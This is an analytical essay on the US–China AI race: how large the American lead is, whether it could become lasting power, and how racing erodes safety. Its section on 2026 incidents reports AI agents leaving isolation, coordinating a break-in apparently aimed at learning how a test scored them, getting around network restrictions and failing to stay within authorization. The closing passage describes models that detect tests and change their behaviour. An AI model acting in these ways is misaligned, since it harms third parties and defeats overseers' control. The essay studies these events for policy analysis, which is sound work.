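By ChinaTalk's own figures, the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best public American models and nine months behind the best private ones, because American companies already keep a model to themselves for two months. If they waited another six months, they would keep each model private for eight. Chinese laboratories would then be 15 months behind the private models if they stayed seven months behind the public ones, but their own compute should keep them within about 13. The gap would therefore be between nine and 13 months, depending on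 how much they had relied on copying.

But the public gap would shrink to between one and five months. Newspapers would report that China had nearly caught up, and customers could choose Chinese models almost as good as the best ones American companies were selling. ChinaTalk accepts that American laboratories would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones. Congress might still find the policy hard to defend, because the evidence that it was working would stay inside the laboratories.

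Delaying release would also make hospitals and power companies wait for the models that could find holes in their software, unless the laboratories gave them early access, as Anthropic did for selected partners with Mythos Preview. Unreleased models would still be worth stealing, and since development would continue at full speed, the policy would do nothing about accidents before release, like those that led OpenAI to pause its training runs in 2026.

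The fourth premise of the case for racing therefore needs revising. Speed helps keep the United States ahead, but as long as Chinese companies can rent American chips and copy American models, they get much of the benefit within months. A moderate slowdown would probably shorten the American lead by less than the length of the slowdown, and with tighter chip controls and better defenses against copying, it might not shorten the lead at all. If the United States halted for a long time and China did not, the United States could lose its lead.

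How large a lead the United States needs is still unsettled and depends on what a lead is worth. Qian found that people in Washington wanted stricter controls so that America would feel safe enough to slow down, but their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. If no one sets a target in advance, people can use "get ahead first" to justify delaying restraint when the lead is seven months, and again when it is 14 months.

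## Whether a lead would turn into lasting power

A lead of seven to nine months is worth racing for only if the leader can use it before the follower catches up. At the extreme, it would bring what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate every rival. Most advocates avoid that term, but Mateusz thinks Amodei's "robust military superiority" and the "decisive" advantage that Aschenbrenner promised in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", mean roughly the same thing.

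According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Aschenbrenner expects AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman AI follows about a year later. That AI would accelerate every other field of science and technology, giving its owner weapons and wealth that no rival could match. For a lead to become lasting power in this way, better models must make research much faster, the research must produce economic and military strength, and the strength must be enough to coerce a country with nuclear weapons. The evidence is weaker for each successive step.

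### Faster research

Recursive self-improvement could make a short lead much more valuable, because a gap that stays the same in months can still grow in capability.

Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows along the same exponential path in both countries, with China seven months behind. If effective compute doubles every *d* months, the United States has 2^(7/*d*) times as much as China.

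| Doubling time | Leader's advantage from seven months |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 11 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |

A 128-fold advantage is seven doublings, or 28 months of progress at one doubling every four months. If AI is now improving at roughly that pace, the leader would be using late-2026 models against a rival with mid-2024 ones. That gap would matter enormously to a hacker, but it is much less clear that it would let one country give orders to another.

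The advantage also depends on the growth continuing. Suppose the doubling time falls from four months to one, stays there for six months, and then progress stops because chips or ideas run out. The leader's advantage peaks at about 76-fold when its burst of faster growth ends. Seven months later, the follower has completed the same burst and caught up. To gain lasting power, the leader would have to use that year to prevent the follower from catching up.

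In practice, China has fewer chips, so it would probably improve more slowly, and the American lead would grow unless China stole the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether any one model would give its owner dominance over everyone whose AI is one generation older. Dominance might take a lead of 15 generations.

Nobody knows how close AI research is to a burst like this. AI agents already do a lot of the engineering at leading laboratories, which Rendall and colleagues describe as arguably an early stage of self-reinforcing progress. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The respondents were predicting something none of them had seen. Epoch AI's and Anthropic's measurements from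 August 2026 conflict on whether any acceleration has begun.

AI can do most of the work in a laboratory without speeding up research very much. Cutting the doubling time from four months to one requires research to run four times as fast. If a quarter of research time now goes to waiting for training runs and experiments, and AI can't shorten the wait, then research can reach that speed only if AI does everything else instantly.

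Ideas may also get harder to find. The feedback loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the quality of the AI doing the research. If it yields less, each round takes longer than the one before and progress slows. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) expect something like this in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, because diminishing returns are normal in technology and AI models have so far needed exponentially more compute for steady gains. They think the final limits will be chips, industrial capacity and electricity. A chip shortage would favor the United States for now, while an electricity shortage would favor China.

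Recursive self-improvement is a serious possibility. But the argument for racing depends on it causing a large acceleration that continues for a long time, and there is still little evidence that it would.

### Economic and military strength

A short head start would add less to an economy than most talk of AI dominance implies. Suppose advanced AI raises growth from 3 percent a year to 10 percent in both countries, and the United States gets it seven months earlier. The American economy would then be about 4 percent larger than if both had started together. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, it would be about 15 percent larger. A gain of that size is worth having and could last, but it falls far short of dominance.

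The United States might do better than this if American companies could lock in the world's customers. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, though they accept that there are strong arguments on both sides. Many users switch between models based on price and convenience, they argue, and AI has few of the network effects that keep people on a social media site. A company whose agents run a customer's accounts may be harder to replace than one that sells a chatbot.

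The military case is stronger. Anthropic claims that when a new model gains an ability such as autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it can field that ability in "weeks, not years". It adds that AI will speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead in AI will become a lead in other military technologies.

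Cyber operations are the best evidence that a lead in AI could turn into lasting power. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities. A country can use such models without building factories first, so one that had them several months before its rival could find holes in the rival's networks while repairing its own.

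Using a leading model to repair software flaws may be worth more to Americans than using it to attack Chinese networks. Repairs keep protecting hospitals and power companies even if China later gets an equivalent model, whereas access to a Chinese network lasts only until someone notices the intrusion. The protection also depends on who gets the model and how quickly they install the fixes, so a government could gain more from a short lead used well than from a long one used badly.

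A major cyberattack also takes more than a list of software flaws. Mateusz gives the example of Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program, which took several years to design and prepare. Its makers needed intelligence about the target and a way to deliver the software. AI developers have less training data for that kind of work than for programming, and China has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran.

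Anthropic's claim of "weeks, not years" is much harder to defend outside cyberspace. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, challenges it in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He traces it to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks, and says there is a lot of evidence that people have exaggerated AI's role in drones there.

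Ding's larger argument comes from his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which examines the spread of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that eventually change nearly every industry. He found that more than ten of these technologies were adopted slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and its main effects came through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons.

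Ding argues that countries rise more by adopting such technologies widely than by inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemicals around 1900, but the United States became the leading economy because its engineers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, partly because American companies used computers more widely.

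One reply is that AI may help people adopt it. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas electric generators could not rewire the factories that used them. A commenter on Ding's post similarly objects that he barely considers whether AI might improve itself very quickly. Ding does offer one piece of evidence, an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any of its code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising agents. Ding argues that an army or a whole economy would need far longer to make such changes.

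The experiment shows that adoption requires reorganization, but it can't show that adoption takes decades, because the engineers did reorganize and the agents have improved since. Ding is probably right about logistics, factories and command structures, where people have to change how they work together, while Anthropic is probably right about software that a small unit can run by itself.

If AI produced a brilliant design for drone swarms, someone would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of details on which officers and companies disagree, and train people or robots to use the drones. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He suspects that the greatest military benefit will go to whichever country uses AI to overhaul its defense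 industry, an overhaul that depends at least as much on the country's government as on its AI models.

Anthropic accepts part of this. It names four fronts in the competition: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It ranks intelligence first but warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Ding thinks this worry is misplaced, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. China's AI Plus initiative is an attempt to adopt AI more successfully than it did cloud computing.

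If adoption matters this much, the United States could gain more from using existing models in its shipyards and government offices than from training the next model two months earlier. It could also do this without accepting any of the risks of speeding up training.

### Coercing a nuclear-armed state

China could lose every battle of a conventional war and still destroy American cities with nuclear weapons. According to Fearon, before the nuclear age a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could ruin the enemy's cities, so a larger economy and army brought safety and power over others. North Korea has about 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it, and the United States, for all its enormous advantages, has not gotten the Kim family to give up its weapons.

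Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker country can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting to survive will accept a very high risk.

An American lead in AI would change this only if it let the United States destroy China's nuclear weapons before China used them, or stop them from reaching their targets. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, lists three ways some theorists think AI could help: finding and destroying all the weapons at once, disabling the networks that command them, and improving missile defenses. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Aschenbrenner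 expects the first. He thinks superintelligent AI could use sensors to find the weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them. LawAI thinks he could be right but is unsure.

To destroy every warhead in a hypothetical arsenal of 600, roughly the size of China's by American estimates, an attack would have to be nearly perfect. If the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each warhead, six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 600 would be about one in 400. To raise that chance to 99 percent, the attacker would have to cut the chance of missing each warhead to about one in 60,000.

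No one could rehearse the attack under real conditions, and Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. The target can make detection harder with decoys, which may be much cheaper to build than the sensors needed to identify them. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon cites, argues from computer science that some of these detection problems cannot be solved by any computer.

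Warheads do not survive or fail independently. A single flaw in a command system might disable many at once, so a cyberattack looks more promising than billions of drones. Fearon replies that nuclear forces already keep many systems off outside networks and could isolate them further by using encrypted signals and code tables printed on paper. He also expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the target repaired its systems.

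Missile defense has a different weakness, since a bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, apparently in part because it worried about American defenses. A desperate country could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could put its missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where American warships couldn't reach them.

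Advocates can always answer that superintelligence would find a way around any defense. Fearon compares this to a game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI can take over an isolated command system by brainwashing the officers who run it, no defense works, and at least five problems may be more serious than nuclear weapons. He adds that it would make little sense to race for such power, because Americans could not trust even their own leaders with it.

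Rendall and colleagues reasonably reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses killed people before modern medicine, when nobody could have described one. They compare humans guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a country with the only superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the Spanish had smallpox and many thousands of local allies as well as steel and horses.

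This reply shows that Fearon can't rule out an AI that ends nuclear deterrence, but it gives no reason to think that a seven-month lead would be enough. The delays that slow the target's countermeasures also slow the attacker, who has to build the sensors and drones, and a few surviving weapons are enough for the target to deter an attack. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI experts don't know nuclear weapons well and that nuclear experts don't necessarily follow the latest AI. That is a reason to treat confident predictions in either direction with some suspicion.

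Lasting power may also depend on whether the AI would cooperate. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests that a superintelligence unwilling to help its own country disempower others would be a strong obstacle to a decisive advantage. An American government seeking world domination would then need an AI with few scruples, and most Americans should not want it to have one.

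A lead could still matter a great deal in conflicts below the nuclear threshold. Fearon thinks the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might seize or defend territory that isn't vital to a nuclear-armed opponent. His example is Taiwan, where better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack. If one side could repair all its own software flaws while disabling its enemy's communications, it would gain a large advantage, at least for a while. This is a solid reason for Americans not to fall far behind. It is also a reason to disperse aircraft, harden bases and keep spare communications, which would help the United States whichever side had the better model.

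Fearon guesses that advanced AI will favor the defender once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground under fire from more accurate weapons. If so, a lead would help the United States more in defending Taiwan than in dictating to Beijing.

### What the leader would do with it

Even a country with overwhelming superiority often fails to get the political result it wants. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. He calls all three abject failures, which goes too far for Iraq, where the United States removed Saddam Hussein but could not control what followed. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have Stone Age technology and have driven off visitors for generations. India could overpower them but has no wish to, and any attempt to make them live differently would probably kill many of them.

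The best counterexamples are Germany and Japan after 1945, which became lasting democracies under occupation. The Allies had first destroyed their armies and many of their cities, and neither country had nuclear weapons.

Arbel and Tokson find only three ways to make a victory in the AI race permanent, since the loser would otherwise keep working on the technology. The winner could conquer its rival, destroy its rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it from then on, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. They think officials who talk about winning should say whether they mean one of these.

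Some technological leads last without force. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on huge investments and on manufacturing skill that is hard to write down. AI ideas spread more easily. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. If any part of the American lead lasts for decades, it will more likely be the lead in chips than the lead in models.

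History also gives little sign that Washington would use force to keep a lead. It did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s, though each was building up its nuclear forces. Mateusz concludes that racing for the power AI would give the United States is pointless if it is unwilling to use that power, unless the plan is to bluff. This is too strong, because military power can deter an attack without being used. But the United States can already deter an attack, and doing so requires much less than dominance.

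Amodei's "entente strategy" is the main attempt to explain how a lead could become lasting influence without a war. A coalition of democracies would first secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would then combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI. As more countries took the offer and supported the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to "give up competing with democracies" and take the benefits than to fight a superior enemy.

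The first part looks more feasible now than it did to Mateusz in 2025. He thought China might match American computing capacity by late 2026, but the United States still has many times as much. A coalition that kept strict chip controls could plausibly stay ahead for several years.

Holding the coalition together would be harder. It needs Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies, which earn a lot of money in China. The benefits it offers would also have to be better than what countries can get from Chinese models, which anyone can download for free. Few governments would change their foreign policy to get an AI model that is only seven months ahead of a free one.

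Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the program under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. The program won friends and helped create the system of international inspections, but India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. Countries that receive advanced AI could likewise use it in ways the coalition did not intend.

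The terms are the greatest difficulty. The bargain is meant to promote democracy, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to accept a strategy that threatens its hold on power. In Fearon's auction, the Party would bid highest to resist that demand. Because the coalition's advantage might be temporary, as Amodei concedes, Beijing could stall and keep building chips. It would also have reason to fear that a coalition strong enough to get these terms would soon demand more.

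The United States has tried to bargain from a technological monopoly before, when it alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control nuclear technology and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, and before the monopoly ended it installed a communist government in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The American arsenal was small, so an advocate could argue that a larger advantage would have worked, but few people now expect an AI lead as clear as having the only bomb.

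The end of the Cold War is a better precedent for Amodei. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc and stayed richer and more attractive than their rival, and Soviet leaders eventually gave up the contest. That took more than 40 years and depended much more on alliances and prosperity than on a lead of a few months in any one technology.

Anthropic now describes the aim more modestly. It wants a lead so that democracies can get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, but it doesn't say what the terms would be. A lead of several months might be enough to win a narrow concession that Beijing could make without endangering the Party, such as safety tests before the release of models that can write cyberattacks. To get that, the United States would have to decide what to ask for, and what to give in return, while it is still ahead.

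## What racing does to safety

Racing reduces safety if safety work delays a model's release. Tests take weeks, safety research uses chips and staff that could train the next model, and a developer that finds a fault may have to hold back a product it was ready to sell. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful competitors, and governments may face a similar choice if they think other countries are taking fewer precautions. Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the dangers in public.

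Advocates of racing can accept all of this and still think racing is worth the loss of safety. Whether they are right depends on how much a race reduces safety and whether the rivalry with China is really what causes the reduction.

### How a race erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between zero (no precautions) and one (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Whether the AI is safe then depends only on the winner's safety level, *s*. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

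A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team builds a safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If *n* teams all choose the same safety *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival, so the team gains ε*se*/μ from the cut. It also loses ε/*n*, because a disaster becomes more likely if it wins. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above one, they choose complete safety.

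The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, meaning that the largest possible difference in skill matters exactly as much as dropping every precaution.

| | No team knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

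In this model, adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, and reducing enmity between teams makes it safer. But extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is unlikely to win against many others.

Ignorance is always safest in this model, an odd result that may not hold in general. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that states which know each other's capabilities usually run less risk than states which know only their own. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover a narrow one cut safety drastically. Knowing each other's capabilities raises the overall risk only when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the odds of winning.

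Armstrong and colleagues find that when every team knows the others' skill, the most skilled team always wins, and its caution depends on its lead over the second team. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5 and still win. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it the same payoff, (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking it.

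In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of one. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity makes the leader twice as careful. The lead is measured against the company in second place, which for OpenAI is more likely to be in San Francisco than in Hangzhou.

### Safer technology and faster developers

Better safety research may not make a race safer, because developers may respond by building more powerful and riskier systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which this can happen. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to halve the risk of any given system. If developers then build more powerful systems that are twice as risky, the danger stays the same.

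People also take more risks when they wear seat belts or bicycle helmets, but the added risk usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. When AI companies compete, it can cancel the whole benefit, because the extra performance also wins business from a rival. A company that already ignores safety is an exception. It will have pushed performance about as far as it can afford to, so it has little room to push further, and the new technique makes its systems safer. Small advances in safety may therefore do the least good among developers who are already fairly careful.

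Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety makes it easier for two companies to sustain a slower pace. But a race may continue even if safety research advances almost as fast as developers can move, because each company expects the other to keep racing.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about competition. In its model, firms that build products on an AI system bear costs when the system is unsafe, so they will pay its developer more for a safer one. Competition among those firms generally raises the developer's investment in safety. But this result is about competition among a developer's customers rather than among developers, and the incentive covers only faults that cost those customers money. It would encourage a developer to fix a system that leaks a bank's records. It does much less to prevent harms that fall on other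 people or that nobody can trace, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies such harms as a reason companies underinvest in safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. In the paper's scenario, three laboratories take AI from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent.

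Labs rush partly because each bears only a fraction of the harm its speed may cause, and partly because each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. Eliminating the contest for the prize before the other cause would close more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Eliminating it after the other cause would close less, and the average of the two is 65 percent. That average assumes the race carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 25 percent, the average falls to 44 percent.

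Gan's numbers describe a scenario, and several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of competition at whatever level makes the companies race as fast as the scenario assumes, so the model can't show that competition is why real companies are hurrying. In the model, three American companies competing for customers are enough to produce a dangerous race, even without a Chinese rival. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less than a rule that bound all three. The safety accord that the leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 would not slow the race in Gan's model, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

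### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A *Brief independent investigation* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

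These findings describe failed isolation and badly configured tests. Companies in less of a hurry might have caught such mistakes, but that is a guess, and nothing in the findings suggests that competition with China caused any hurry.

Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions on September 20, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models.

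OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October, about a month after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. Chinese laboratories seven to nine months behind seem unlikely to be the reason for such a tight schedule. Competition from American companies is a more plausible reason, although a company may also release models quickly because customers want them.

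The pauses are hard to explain with the simplest race models. OpenAI stopped even though it had close American rivals and no large lead. Perhaps a break-in at another company makes the consequences of carelessness immediate in a way that a theoretical risk of catastrophe does not. OpenAI also lost weeks of training because of unsafe development, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that skipping precautions always saves time.

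Anthropic's decision in February shows competitive pressure more directly. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition covers competitors of any nationality, but those close enough to trigger it were mostly American. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month, found only limited evidence on whether companies' voluntary measures work in the long term.

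Pressure from abroad is clearest at the Pentagon. Its head, Pete Hegseth, wrote in a January 2026 memo on military AI that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". The armed forces have no commercial competitors, so he must have had foreign rivals in mind, of which China is the main one. The memo is about how quickly the military should adopt AI, not how quickly laboratories should train it. But a large customer that says it will tolerate imperfect alignment gives its suppliers less reason to delay a product until they have fixed its alignment.

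China therefore seems to matter more to what officials say about speed than to the daily pressure on the laboratories.

### Whether a larger lead would buy safety

Anthropic instead argues that if a close race makes companies and governments careless, the remedy is an American lead wide enough that the race is no longer close.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the leader's safety supports this. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) partly supports it too. The paper models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the follower is not very capable, or the two sides are only moderately adversarial, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Keeping China well behind could therefore make China more careful too. Highly adversarial rivals are the dangerous case, so a policy that widened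 the lead but made relations much worse might gain nothing.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

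The two researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held up. Players facing a 90 percent maximum chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60 percent. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, they found that the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

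This result seems to support Anthropic's argument only weakly. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and it applied when both players had just chosen safely. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that a bigger lead went with slightly more risk-taking. If that pattern is real, someone who gets ahead by taking risks may not stop once ahead. Each player in the experiment also risked only their own winnings, while a laboratory that loses control of a powerful model endangers everyone.

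A larger problem is that the United States could be two years ahead of China while its three best laboratories were within weeks of one another, and each would still fear losing customers to the other two. But a national lead can remove the excuse for not regulating them. A government that knew China was far behind could impose a common pace on American companies, and in Gan's model a common pace does far more good than one company's restraint. This is the strongest form of Anthropic's argument, but it requires a government willing to act.

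Gan's figures also suggest that seven months of delay, if all the laboratories shared it, would leave the chance of catastrophe above 55 percent, down from 75. The first month would lower the total hazard by 0.083 from a starting level of 1.39, and each further month would lower it by less, so seven months would remove less than 0.58. Using the whole American lead for delay would be worthwhile in a scenario that dangerous, but would not make it safe. Extra safety research during the delay would lower the risk further.

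Leopold Aschenbrenner made the classic argument that a healthy lead would give the United States room to "cash in" parts of it for extra alignment work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues, who quote this passage, reply that he assumed Washington would regard safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has sought global AI dominance and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

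Companies have occasionally used a lead to be more cautious. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers in 2023, after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that they could fix their software first. In both cases Anthropic delayed a release but kept developing its models. The pauses of summer 2026 slowed development, but they followed accidents. OpenAI's two-week pause in August was about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead over China.

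No American government has used the country's lead in AI to slow development. That doesn't prove that none would, since most politicians have only recently become aware of the danger. But anyone who defends racing as a way to gain time for safety should be able to say when the United States would slow down.

### Whether safety research needs the newest models

Slowing AI development would improve safety less if it also slowed alignment research, which may need frontier models to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that results from weak models often don't carry over to strong ones. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and use it to align stronger models. Google DeepMind also expects AI to help people oversee AI.

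The events of 2026 lend this some support, because nobody could have learned how hundreds of capable agents cooperate in a break-in by studying the chatbots of 2023.

Safety researchers need access to frontier models, which is a reason to reach a given level of capability at some point. But they can keep studying a model after its developer stops training the next one, and METR's investigation used agents that already existed. The need for access doesn't show that researchers learn more when a successor arrives every few weeks.

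The value of delay depends on whether safety knowledge comes with time or with more capable models. Gan assumes it comes with time, so that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds, whichever models the researchers have. Under that assumption delay is valuable, but if researchers learned nothing without new models, it would only prolong exposure to the systems already in use. Both time and capability probably matter, because a new model raises questions that nobody could have studied before, and researchers then need time to answer them.

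Racing can also leave safety research short of resources. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to the team working on its automated researcher. According to a *Fortune* report that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, the company never kept that promise and disbanded the team in 2024. A developer that wanted speed for the sake of safety research would presumably have given the team its promised share.

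### American and Chinese safety practice

If American laboratories are much more careful than Chinese ones, an American win could be safer for everyone. Anthropic gives figures that favor the American laboratories. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested models using a common technique for getting around refusals. One version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused weapons-related requests far less often than American frontier models did.

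Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone who downloads one can remove any safeguards it has. This is dangerous if the models become good enough to help someone make a biological weapon.

The figures have limits. Anthropic competes with these companies, a laboratory may run tests it doesn't publish, and the count of 13 predates most of the events described here. More importantly, refusing malicious requests guards against misuse by people, and none of the figures measures how well a laboratory controls its own agents. The public evidence on control from 2026 is mostly about American failures, partly because American models are more capable and partly because American companies disclosed what went wrong. Chinese laboratories may have had similar accidents without disclosing them, or their models may not yet be able to cause them.

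Even if one side is more careful about safety, that might not justify helping it go faster. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidies for developers who care more about safety than their competitors don't reliably reduce risk unless those developers care much more. The difference between American and Chinese models looks large on misuse, but nobody knows how large it is on control. An American policy of cutting tests to save time would shrink whatever margin there is.

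### Why loss of control would defeat the winner

The most powerful AI in the world benefits the country that builds it only if the AI does what that country wants. Rendall and colleagues explain that this is hard to guarantee because developers train AI by rewarding behavior they like, and many different goals can produce the same behavior. A system may behave well in training for reasons its developers don't understand, then act differently once people rely on it. Tests may not reveal the problem, because frontier systems can often detect them and sometimes change their behavior in response.

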